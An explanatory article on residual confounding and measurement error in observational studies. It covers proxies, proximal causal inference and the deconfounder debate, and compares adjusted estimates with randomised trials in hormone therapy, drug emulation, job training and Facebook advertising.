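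A data set may not even show the order of events. Suppose an AI agent receives the firm's figures on training, job level and pay without documentation. If the firm recorded the job levels after the training, as in the example, the effect of training is 1 and the agent should not adjust for job level. If the firm recorded them before the training, and job level is the only confounder, the agent should adjust for it, and the effect is −0.5. The figures are the same in both cases, so the agent has to find out when the firm recorded the job levels.

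## What is left when a confounder is measured badly or only through proxies?

An analyst who has chosen the right covariates may still have only a rough measurement of the most important one. Early evaluations of Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children, found that children in its summer-only version did worse on an educational test than children who had not attended, even after adjustment for socioeconomic status. This made the programme look harmful, but in 1970 the psychologist Donald Campbell and a colleague objected that the evaluators had measured socioeconomic status with error, so adjusting for it could not fully correct for the differences between the two groups. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, recount that later analyses allowed for this error and ruled out any harm, leaving disagreement about whether the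 programme had helped.

### The formula

The reliability of a measurement, $L$, is the share of its variance that comes from the thing it is meant to measure. If $L=0.7$, the other 30% of the variance is noise.

Suppose that an exposure $X$ and a confounder $U$ both have variance 1 and correlation $r$, that $U$ raises the outcome $Y$ by $g$ per unit, and that $X$ has no effect. Without adjustment, a regression gives $X$ a coefficient of $gr$, which is pure bias. The analyst doesn't have $U$, only a measurement $M$ (rescaled to variance 1) whose errors are unrelated to everything else. The correlation between $M$ and $U$ is $\sqrt L$, so the covariance of $M$ with $X$ is $r\sqrt L$ and its covariance with $Y$ is $g\sqrt L$. In a regression of $Y$ on $X$ and $M$, the coefficient of $X$ is

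$$\frac{gr-(g\sqrt L)(r\sqrt L)}{1-(r\sqrt L)^2}=gr\cdot\frac{1-L}{1-Lr^2}$$

With $r=g=0.5$ and $L=0.7$, adjustment reduces the bias from 0.25 to 0.09, so 36% of it remains. If the exposure does have an effect, the estimate equals that effect plus the same 0.09.

The numerator, $1-L$, is the part of the confounding that the measurement misses. The denominator reflects the bias amplification described earlier, because adjusting for $M$ also removes some of the variation in the exposure. This table gives the share of the bias that remains.

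| Reliability $L$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 13% | 24% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 36% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 57% | 74% |

The remaining bias has the same sign as the original bias, so it can also hide a real effect when the confounding is opposite in direction to the exposure's effect. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* found this in simulations.

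### Larger samples make the error more certain

The bias stays at 0.09 as the sample grows, but the standard error shrinks. If the outcome has variance 1, the standard error in this example is almost exactly $1/\sqrt n$, so the expected $t$ statistic is about $0.09\sqrt n$. That is 1.3 for 200 people, 2.9 for 1,000 and 9 for 10,000. So an exposure with no effect is statistically significant in about a quarter of studies with 200 people, about four fifths of studies with 1,000, and practically every study with 10,000.

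Brunner and Austin proved in general that when a confounder is measured with noise and is correlated with the exposure, the rate of false positives (the Type I error rate) tends to 100% as the sample grows. They also simulated 75 million data sets, covering 7,500 combinations of sample size, correlation, reliability and distribution. In one set of simulations, exposure and confounder both had a reliability of 0.90, which is high for social science, their correlation was 0.75, and the confounder explained half the variance of the outcome. The usual test, which should give 5% false positives, gave 10% with 50 people, 31% with 250 and 83% with 1,000. When the correlation was 0.25, the rate with 1,000 people was 12%.

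The estimate can also be significant in the wrong direction. In another simulation, Brunner and Austin gave the confounder a reliability of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 with the exposure. The confounder raised the outcome by one unit and the exposure lowered it. When the true effect of the exposure was around −0.76, the bias cancelled it and the test detected almost no effect. As the true effect moved closer to zero but stayed negative, significant positive estimates became more common.

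Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni brought the problem to a wider audience of psychologists in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016). They criticized claims of incremental validity, meaning claims that a variable predicts an outcome even after the researcher has controlled for others. They found more than 300,000 hits on Google Scholar for "after controlling for" and "after adjusting for". They concluded that using multiple regression to support such claims leads to "extremely high false positive rates under realistic parameter regimes". The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with the warning, but in *Problems with "incremental validity"* he objected to counting false positives, since he doubts that any effect in psychology is exactly zero. Yarkoni replied that the same problem arises when researchers estimate effects instead of testing them, as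 the formula above also implies.

If the exposure's reliability stays fixed, a better measurement of the confounder always leaves less bias. Some researchers have reported that a moderately reliable measurement can leave more bias than a very unreliable one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* identifies this as an artifact, and its own derivation doesn't force the exposure and the confounder to have the same reliability. When the two are equally reliable, reliabilities of 0.1 and 0.7 leave the same bias in the example above, about 0.07 per standard deviation of the measured exposure, because at 0.1 the measured exposure is mostly noise and hardly correlates with anything, including the confounder.

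The damage also depends on how strong the confounding is. Lee and Burstyn (2016), in *Identification of confounder in epidemiologic data contaminated by measurement error in covariates*, examined blood mercury and depression in 6,911 American adults, with fish consumption as the suspected confounder. They simulated data in which mercury had no effect. When fish consumption was measured with a reliability of about 0.67 or better, roughly 80% of the adjusted analyses correctly found no effect. The other 20% or so were false positives, a far lower rate than in Brunner and Austin's worst cases but still several times the nominal rate.

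Epidemiologists sometimes look at how much an association shrinks after adjustment. In the Million Women Study, a large British cohort, adjustment reduced the test statistic linking physical activity to combinations of cardiovascular diseases by 85–90%, compared with at most about 50% for most other risk factors. *Risk factors for multimorbidity of cardiovascular diseases* takes this as a sign of substantial potential for residual confounding, because the covariates were imprecise. The formula supports that reading, since the same kind of statistic would fall by 87% in the example with $L=0.7$, where the exposure has no effect. Confounding alone could therefore explain roughly all of the association that remains for physical activity, although a modest real benefit would also fit the figures.

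### How much more proxies help

If one measurement is noisy, an analyst can add others. Suppose there are five proxies for the confounder, each with a reliability of 0.7, and their errors are independent. Their average has a reliability of 0.92, because the errors partly cancel, and about 10% of the bias remains. With 100 such proxies, less than 1% would remain.

Errors are often not independent. Someone who wants to appear healthy will understate smoking on every questionnaire. If half of the error variance is shared among the proxies, averaging removes only the other half:

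| Number of proxies | Independent errors | Half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 22% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 22% |

Adding more of these proxies never controls for the confounder better than using two with independent errors. The estimate also stabilizes as more are added, which makes the adjustment look successful. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) warns that when an estimate converges as an investigator adds confounders one by one, it may have reached the true association, or the survey may lack an important confounder. A research agent that adds covariates until the estimate stops changing could stop with more than a fifth of the bias remaining.

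Researchers often get many proxies for a confounder from a long questionnaire. In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett (2026) simulated a study of college and income in which motivation was the only confounder and 1,000 people answered 100 yes-or-no questions about it. Adjusting for the total score left an average bias of 0.05 standard deviations, about 94% less than the bias of about 0.77 that the simulation's equations imply without adjustment. Entering all 100 answers separately left about as much bias as using the total score. Even so, the 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Methods that reweight people by their estimated probability of going to college left larger biases of 0.10 to 0.13.

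### Categories and wrong answers

The formula also covers a confounder cut into categories if $L$ is replaced by the squared correlation between the original and categorised versions. For a normally distributed confounder split at the median, that value is 0.64, which leaves 43% of the bias when $r=0.5$. Separating only the top tenth leaves 72%, while using five equal groups leaves 13%. Measurement error adds to this loss. If the confounder had a reliability of 0.7 before the median split, 62% of the bias remains.

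Splitting a variable into categories can also create apparent differences between groups. *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* uses lung function data from 377 Norwegian medical students. When height was measured in centimetres, the regression gave no sign that it mattered more for one sex than for the other. When height was instead split to separate the tallest tenth of each sex from the rest, being tall seemed to add 65 litres per minute to men's peak flow but only 16 to women's, a statistically significant difference. An analyst looking for subgroup differences could easily have reported this as a finding.

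When a yes-or-no confounder is measured badly, some people are put in the wrong category. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* (Lee, Coombs and Afolalu, 2019) gives an example. Among teenagers who have never smoked, one in five vapes, and one in five has some trait, such as a taste for risk, that multiplies the odds of taking up smoking by 4. The odds of vaping are 5 times as high among those with the trait, and vaping itself has no effect on smoking. A study that ignores the trait will find an odds ratio of 1.63 for vaping. Adjusting for a perfect record of the trait brings this down to 1. But if 10% of teenagers give the wrong answer about the trait, in either direction, the adjusted odds ratio is about 1.27, and if 20% do, it is about 1.44.

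Lee and colleagues, who include staff of the tobacco company Philip Morris, found that none of the 15 studies they reviewed had corrected for such errors. They conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated a gateway effect. Their criticism of the studies is fair, but a meta-analysis of nine of those studies gave an adjusted odds ratio of 3.62, and a single confounder like the one in the example is far too weak to produce that.

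In the vaping example, adjusting for the misclassified trait moves the estimate only part of the way to the truth. Epidemiologists long assumed that this always happens with a binary confounder if the mistakes are unrelated to exposure and outcome. Elizabeth Ogburn and Tyler VanderWeele proved it in 2012 under the further condition that the confounder pushes the outcome in the same direction among exposed and unexposed people.

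Without that condition, adjustment can make the estimate worse. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate of severely ill patients from 30% to 70% and lowers that of mildly ill patients from 70% to 30%. Half of all patients are severely ill, so the average effect is zero. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The recovery rate is then 62% in both the treated and untreated groups, so the unadjusted comparison happens to be correct. If the hospital records only 60% of the severe cases as severe, an analyst who adjusts for recorded severity will find that the drug raises recovery by about 4 percentage points.

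### When the exposure is mismeasured too

So far we have assumed that the exposure is measured accurately. Noise in the exposure normally shrinks its estimated effect, and adjustment makes the shrinkage worse. Suppose the true exposure has a variance of 2, half of which comes from a covariate, and measurement adds noise with a variance of 1. Two thirds of the variance in the measured exposure is then real, so the regression estimate is two thirds of the true effect. Adjusting for the covariate removes half of the real variance and none of the noise. This leaves equal amounts of each, so the estimate falls to half of the true effect. *Amplification of Bias Due to Exposure Measurement Error* (Richardson, Keil and Cole, 2021) reports matching simulation results, with estimates of 0.66 and 0.50 for a true effect of 1.

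In that simulation the covariate did not affect the outcome, so there was no reason to adjust for it. But the problem also occurs with real confounders. If the covariate raised the outcome by one unit, the upward bias from confounding would exactly offset the shrinkage, so the unadjusted estimate would be the correct value of 1, and adjustment would halve it.

Richardson and colleagues also simulated a study with five covariates, four of which were confounders whose biases cancelled. The estimate was 0.86 with no covariates. Adding the covariates one at a time changed it to 0.66, 0.80, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.50. An analyst who assumed that each change meant less confounding would have ended up with the worst estimate of the series. This does not happen when the exposure has no effect, because there is no effect to shrink. The risk is greatest for covariates that strongly predict the exposure and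 only weakly predict the outcome.

### Correcting for the error

Statisticians can correct for measurement error if they know enough about it. Regression calibration replaces the noisy measurement with the best prediction of the true confounder from the measurement and the exposure. In the example with $r=g=0.5$ and $L=0.7$, that prediction is $0.18X+0.76M$. The prediction includes $0.18X$ because, among people with the same measurement, those with more exposure also have more of the true confounder. This is why adjusting for the measurement alone leaves a bias of 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. A regression of the outcome on the exposure and the prediction gives the exposure a coefficient of 0, the correct value.

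However, the analyst has to know the reliability to calculate the 0.18 and the 0.76. If the true reliability is 0.7, assuming 0.8 gives a corrected estimate of 0.04, and assuming 0.6 gives −0.06. *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling* (2026) lists several alternatives, such as multiple imputation and simulation extrapolation, and notes that they require information about the type and size of the error. Most data sets contain only one measurement of each variable, so they don't provide this information.

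Brunner and Austin recommend measuring everything twice, preferably on different occasions and with different instruments. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the two measurements equals the reliability. If the reliability is 0.7 but half of the error variance is shared, the correlation is 0.85, and a correction based on it leaves 22% of the bias. The same 22% remained with an unlimited number of such proxies, because repetition reveals only the errors that differ between measurements.

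Latent-variable models estimate the measurement error and the effect together. The analyst specifies how the hidden trait produces the answers to each question and how it affects the exposure and the outcome, then fits all the equations at once. Brunner and Austin favour structural equation models, which are of this kind, as do Westfall and Yarkoni. Gelman supports latent-variable models in principle but thinks structural equation models often make things worse, because researchers use them to separate influences that the data cannot separate. Yarkoni replied that this was a complaint about how people use the models. Both can be right, but if a researcher has only one measurement of the trait, no model can separate noise from signal without outside information.

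Perrett tested a joint model on data from an experiment that randomly assigned people to training in mathematics or vocabulary. The experimenters had first asked everyone which they preferred. Dropping the people who did not get their preference left a data set in which everyone had, in effect, chosen their own training. In the full experiment, the estimated effect of the mathematics training was 0.76 points on a later test. On the reduced data, ordinary regressions that adjusted for a 12-question pretest and other covariates gave estimates of 1.19 to 1.24, weighting methods gave 0.99 to 1.19, and the joint model gave 0.73.

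One close match is limited evidence, since both the benchmark and the estimates have sampling error. The joint model also assumes that ability affects choices and scores in a simple parametric way. Causal forests and similar machine learning methods are the usual way to relax that kind of assumption, but they still use the scores or answers as recorded, so they don't solve the measurement problem.

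### Proximal causal inference

Wang Miao, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues developed a method that works without knowing how reliable any proxy is. Proximal causal inference instead requires two proxies that play different roles. A treatment-inducing proxy, $Z$, may affect the exposure but has no connection with the outcome except through the exposure and the hidden confounder. An outcome-inducing proxy, $W$, may affect the outcome but has no connection with the exposure or with $Z$ except through the hidden confounder. (Epidemiologists call such variables negative controls when they use them to test for bias.)

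In a vaccine study, for example, the hidden confounder might be how readily people seek medical care. *Semiparametric proximal causal inference* (2020) mentions earlier immunisation visits as a treatment-inducing proxy and diagnoses such as injuries and eye or ear disorders as outcome-inducing proxies. The vaccine does not prevent injuries, but people who see doctors often will have more injuries on record.

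The linear case shows how the method works. Take the same example, with two measurements of reliability 0.7 and independent errors, and suppose that the exposure has a true effect of 0.10. Regressing each of $W$ and $Y$ on the exposure and $Z$ gives

$$W\approx 0.18X+0.76Z,\qquad Y\approx 0.19X+0.38Z$$

Since $Z$ is related to $Y$ only through the confounder and the exposure, the ratio 0.38/0.76 = 0.5 is how much the outcome changes when the confounder raises $W$ by one unit. Confounding therefore accounts for 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 of the exposure's coefficient in the second equation, and the remaining 0.10 is the exposure's effect. Adjusting for both proxies as ordinary covariates would have left 22% of the bias. Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, do this calculation with a two-stage regression, which standard software can run.

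When the relationships are not linear, the analyst looks for a bridge function $h$ of the exposure and $W$ that satisfies

$$E(Y\mid a,z)=\sum_w h(a,w)\,P(w\mid a,z)$$

for every exposure level $a$ and every value $z$. The average of $h(a,W)$ over the population is then the average outcome if everybody had exposure $a$. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) credits this approach to a 2018 paper by Miao and colleagues.

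The method also needs completeness, which means that the proxies must vary enough to reflect every variation in the confounder. If all the variables are categorical, each proxy must have at least as many categories as the confounder. A yes-or-no proxy has too few if the confounder is a smoking history that distinguishes never, light and heavy smokers. Researchers can't count the categories of an unobserved confounder, so they have to judge whether this condition holds, as they do with the conditions about the roles of $Z$ and $W$. Even when the conditions hold, the estimate can be unstable. If $Z$ barely predicted $W$, the 0.76 above would be close to zero, and dividing by it would magnify any sampling error.

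Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues applied the method to 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter inserted into the heart during their first day in intensive care. An ordinary regression with all the covariates estimated that the catheter shortened survival over the next 30 days by 1.25 days (standard error 0.28). The proximal estimate was 1.80 days (standard error 0.43). The proxies were four blood measurements, which an algorithm assigned to the two roles according to how strongly each predicted treatment or survival. Its choice of carbon dioxide pressure as a treatment-inducing proxy and acidity as an outcome-inducing one is hard to defend, because the two proxies should have no direct connection and carbon dioxide makes blood more acidic. The measurements also came from the same 24 hours as the catheter, so the catheter may have influenced them.

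*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) points out that the method generally gives a biased answer when a proxy is invalid. According to *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026), the assumptions are most credible when the order of events, the study design or scientific knowledge supports them. In the catheter study, an algorithm did the sorting instead, so the larger estimate is not clearly better than the smaller one.

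### The deconfounder dispute

Some data sets have no obvious proxies but many possible causes. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), by Yixin Wang and David Blei, proposed that the causes themselves could reveal a missing confounder. Their follow-up, *Multiple Causes* (2019), uses the example of diet and body fat. Each food is a possible cause, and an unrecorded lifestyle affects both what people eat and how much fat they carry. Because lifestyle affects how much people eat of many foods, those amounts are correlated, so people who eat broccoli also eat granola bars. In Wang and Blei's method, called the deconfounder, the analyst fits a factor model to find a hidden variable that would explain these correlations, then adjusts for that variable as a substitute for lifestyle. The method assumes that no unrecorded confounder affects only one of the causes.

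D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, gave counterexamples and argued that the observed data are generally compatible with contradictory causal explanations. Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, traced the error to the inference that a variable that makes the causes independent of one another must also make them independent of the potential outcomes.

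One of their counterexamples, retold with food, has four equally large groups of people, who eat only burgers, only pizza, both or neither. Neither food affects weight. Everyone who eats exactly one of them would be overweight on any diet, and everyone else would be slim on any diet. Because eating burgers and eating pizza are uncorrelated, fitting a factor model yields no substitute confounder. Yet in the data, everyone who eats exactly one of the foods is overweight and nobody else is.

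In *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, Wang and Blei (2020) answered that the counterexamples violate the method's assumptions. They used a refined version of the assumptions suggested by Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang, which requires a variable that makes the causes independent, removes all confounding when combined with the recorded covariates, and is determined exactly by the causes. They conceded in a footnote that one counterexample did satisfy their original assumption about single-cause confounders.

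Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the new assumptions are sufficient, but called the resulting claim unsurprising because it amounts to saying that a factor model can recover a confounder that follows a factor model. They also saw a new problem, a failure of positivity. If diet determines the lifestyle variable exactly, nobody can compare arbitrary diets among people with the same lifestyle, because a different diet usually implies a different lifestyle. Wang and Blei acknowledge that positivity fails for the whole set of causes, and say their theorems therefore rely on further technical assumptions.

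A linear example shows that measuring many causes with a shared confounder can reduce the bias in each cause's estimated effect but not in their combined effect. Suppose that each of $k$ foods has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with lifestyle, that nothing else connects the foods, and that lifestyle raises body fat by 0.5. If we regress body fat on all the foods, with no factor model, the bias in each food's coefficient is $0.25/(0.75+0.25k)$, which is 0.25 for one food, 0.08 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. The other foods act as proxies for lifestyle, and with enough of them an ordinary regression estimates each food's effect with little bias. *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (2020) makes the argument in its title. But the biases add up across the whole diet. For a one-unit increase in every food, the total bias is 0.77 with ten foods and 0.97 with a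 hundred.

A large number of measured causes can replace a missing confounder when the confounder affects nearly all of them and the question is about the effects of only one or a few. They don't help with a confounder that affects a single cause, such as a digestive illness that makes people avoid milk and lose weight. D'Amour criticized Wang and Blei's work but called it an important contribution in a published *Comment* (2019). He suggested adding proxy variables or using their description of multi-cause confounding for sensitivity analysis. Wang and Blei write that their method, the deconfounder, is "not a turnkey solution to causal inference" and that researchers still have to try to measure the confounders.

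## How far have adjusted estimates missed the results of experiments?

Researchers have sometimes answered the same question both by adjusting observational data and by assigning people at random. The gap between the two answers measures the error of adjustment if both studies compare the same treatments in the same kind of people over the same period. The studies of hormone therapy, the best-known case of a mismatch, did not meet all of these conditions.

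### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that taking hormones after menopause protected women's hearts. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which women who took estrogen with progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease.

The Nurses' Health Study, which began following American nurses in 1976, produced a similar estimate. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) reported on 70,533 postmenopausal women, who had 1,258 major coronary events. After adjustment for age, current hormone users had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never used hormones. Adjusting for weight, smoking, blood pressure and other risk factors raised this to 0.61. Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64, a change small enough that someone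 who adds covariates until the estimate settles would have stopped there.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen with progestin or to a placebo. It stopped this trial early, after an average of 5.2 years, because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003), in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, reported that the hormone group had 1.24 times the placebo group's rate of heart disease (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54), or 39 cases per 10,000 women a year against 33. In the first year the ratio was 1.81. The estimate from the nurses' study for the same combination of hormones was 0.64, about half the trial's 1.24, and pointed to a lower rate of heart disease instead of a higher one.

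Residual confounding was the obvious possible explanation, since women who choose hormones may be healthier in ways that questionnaires don't record. But the two studies also began follow-up at different points in hormone use. The trial followed women from their first pill. The nurses' study compared women who were already taking hormones with women who never had, and users in their first recorded year of use contributed only 8% of the users' follow-up.

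Suppose that 1,000 women start hormones and 1,000 do not, and that 20 in each group have arteries so vulnerable that they will have a heart attack within ten years with or without hormones. Without hormones, two of these women have their heart attack each year. Hormones prevent none of the heart attacks but bring some forward, so that six happen in the first year and 14 in the next nine. If a study enrols the healthy survivors of both groups after one year, it will count 14 heart attacks among users and 18 among non-users, and hormones will appear to cut the risk by 22%. The groups were identical at the outset, so confounding did not cause the error. *Point*, a commentary on studies that enrol existing users, gives this explanation for the hormone results.

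Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the nurses' data as a sequence of trials, each comparing women who had just started estrogen with progestin with eligible women who had not. Starters had 1.42 times the rate of heart disease in the first two years (0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 times over the whole follow-up (0.78 to 1.18). The ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement with the trial. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease* applied a similar design to Swedish registers and also found no significant protection or harm from the main oral hormone treatments, with ratios of 0.93 to 1.13.

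The intervals in the nurses' reanalysis are wide, and 0.96 is still lower than 1.24, so some confounding may remain. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* (Prentice, Langer and colleagues, 2005) compared the trial's results with those of 53,054 women whom the Women's Health Initiative had only observed. After adjustment for age, the observational hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39% to 48% lower than the trial's. They became similar once the analysis accounted for both confounding and time since starting hormones, though some difference remained for stroke. Timing therefore accounted for a large part of the error, and adjusting for more covariates would not have corrected that part.

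### Drug trials repeated in insurance records

Hernán and colleagues' approach of copying a trial's design in observational data is now known among epidemiologists as target trial emulation. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang and Schneeweiss used it to emulate 32 drug trials with three American databases of insurance claims (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, 2023). For each trial, they imitated the entry criteria, followed patients from the start of treatment, and matched them on the propensity score, the estimated probability of receiving a treatment given the covariates. They sought balance on more than 100 characteristics and registered every protocol before comparing outcomes.

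The correlation between database and trial results was 0.82, and 66% of the database estimates fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Conditions were favourable because the project chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders appear in insurance claims. The table gives five of the results as ratios of risk.

| Trial | Condition treated | Trial result | Database, before matching | Database, after matching |
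|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| EINSTEIN PE | Blood clots in the lungs | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

For 29 of the trials, Wang and Schneeweiss give a pooled ratio before and after matching. Matching moved 21 of these ratios closer to the trial's result, moved seven further away and left one unchanged. The median gap between database and trial fell from a factor of 1.31 to 1.13, but many of these drugs have effects no larger than the remaining gap. In SAVOR-TIMI, the drug made no difference to the outcome, while the database showed a 19% reduction, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.86.

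Agreement was much better when the databases allowed a close copy of the trial. In the 16 closest emulations, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of the estimates fell inside the trial's confidence interval, compared with 0.53 and 50% in the other 16. Wang and Schneeweiss divided the emulations this way after the fact, which weakens the comparison as evidence. They also caution that the effects of design differences, chance and residual confounding are hard to separate. A stricter test came from two trials that were still running when the project made its estimates. For CAROLINA, the database estimate was 0.91 and the trial result was 0.98. For PRONOUNCE, the database estimate was 1.35 and the trial result was 1.28, but the trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so a wide range of estimates would have fallen inside it.

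A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has since found the same pattern in 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including most of those in RCT-DUPLICATE, from 49 studies. On average the emulated ratio was 0.97 times the trial's (0.92 to 1.03), so there was little systematic error, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The correlation was only 0.58, and 18 of the 106 emulations missed by a factor of more than about 1.4. Among the 62 closest emulations the correlation was 0.83. (A correction in July 2026 changed the figures slightly but not the main conclusions.) In cancer research, *Target trial emulation in oncology* similarly found that 9 of 21 emulations agreed with their trials on both the estimate and its significance. The studies that agreed had reproduced a median of 80% of the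 trials' eligibility criteria, compared with 52% for the others.

Wang, Tang and colleagues describe a reanalysis of RCT-DUPLICATE by Heyard and colleagues, who traced much of the disagreement between the trials and the observational studies that copied them to three features of the trials: treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims do not record drugs; patients had to give up an existing medicine on entry, which few do in ordinary care; or the drug took a long time to work, and ordinary patients stop taking drugs sooner than trial participants do. In such cases the two studies estimate different effects, so both estimates may be correct.

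This does not show that the observational studies were free of confounding. In the 50 pairs that relied on insurance claims, the emulated ratios averaged 11% below the trials', which makes treatments look more protective than they are. Nearly all the emulators could also look up the trial's result beforehand, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration, so some failed emulations may never have been published. In an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues, observational studies published before the corresponding trials overestimated treatment effects on mortality by about 31%.

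### Job training

Economists began such comparisons in the 1980s. Robert LaLonde used data from National Supported Work, an American programme that had randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to up to a year of training or to a control group. Among the 722 men in his sample, training raised 1978 earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and ran the regressions that economists of the time would have used. Many of these regressions produced estimates of large earnings losses from training. The estimates varied widely, and a model's fit to the data gave little guidance on which estimate to trust.

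The survey men were a poor comparison group because they had earned far more than the men in the experiment. Imbens and Xu (2024) report in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that average 1975 earnings were about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, but about $3,000 in the experiment. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba responded to LaLonde by discarding survey men who did not resemble the trainees. They also restricted the experiment to men whose 1974 earnings were on record. Training had raised these men's earnings by $1,794, and Dehejia and Wahba's estimates came close to that figure. Many economists took this as a vindication of propensity scores.

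Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with a range of modern estimators, including double machine learning. With the larger survey, the trainees' raw earnings were $8,497 below the survey men's, yet every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near $1,794. With the other survey, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. When Imbens and Xu kept only comparable men from that survey, the estimates agreed better with one another, but all were negative, while the experiment gave a gain of $306 for the same trainees. (The samples were by then so small that this difference was not statistically significant.)

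They also used the estimators to measure the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. The true effect is zero, and the experimental data gave roughly that. All the estimators that used survey data showed large losses. The trainees evidently differed from the survey men in some way the remaining covariates did not capture, so the close match to $1,794 was at least partly luck. Imbens and Xu write that the match may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". In LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks the 1974 earnings, most of the modern estimates are negative too.

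Estimates for particular kinds of people were less accurate than estimates of the average effect. A causal forest on the experimental data estimated effects of training from −$236 to $3,817, depending on a man's characteristics. With the larger survey as the comparison group, the range was −$5,667 to $7,102, even though the average effect was about right.

### Advertising on Facebook

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether richer data than LaLonde's handful of covariates would solve the problem. They used 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in late 2019 and early 2020, with a median of 7.3 million users each. Every experiment randomly withheld the advertisement from a control group. To imitate an advertiser who had run no experiment, they set that group aside and compared users who saw the advertisement with eligible users who happened not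 to.

They used deep neural networks to adjust for more than 5,000 features of each user, including age, number of friends, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raised the rate of some action among the people who saw it.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity-score matching |
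|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Adjusting with double machine learning brought the estimate closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison was in about four fifths of cases, and it removed at least half of the error in more than half of them. But the adjusted estimate still differed significantly from the experimental one about three quarters of the time.

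When an effect is small, a modest difference between the groups being compared can make the estimate several times too large. An advertisement that raises purchases by 5% will appear to raise them by 24% if the people who saw it would have bought 18% more often than the comparison group even without it. Such differences are likely on Facebook, because an automated auction determines who sees each advertisement, partly by how likely users seem to respond. The auction uses constantly changing information, most of which the company doesn't store for later analysis. Gordon and colleagues therefore regard the failure as more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". The adjusted estimates had smaller errors for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before.

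### When observational evidence is enough

The link between smoking and lung cancer is the standard example of a causal conclusion reached without a trial. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients with other hospital patients in Britain in 1950, and later followed British doctors for decades. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might cause both a taste for cigarettes and cancer.

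Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smoking were harmless and a gene explained the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, 90% of smokers would have to carry it, even if nobody without the gene ever got lung cancer. Nobody knew of such a gene. The risk also rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and fell after people quit, and tobacco tar caused tumours in mice. By the same arithmetic, a harmful trait only 1.6 times as common among non-users of hormones could be enough to produce the relative risk of 0.64 found in the nurses who used them.

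A large association is not sufficient, though. It must be larger than any plausible difference between the groups could produce. The trainees earned $15,204 less than the men in LaLonde's smaller survey, but training did not cause that gap. The surveyed men had been earning several times as much as the trainees before the training, which could plainly account for it.

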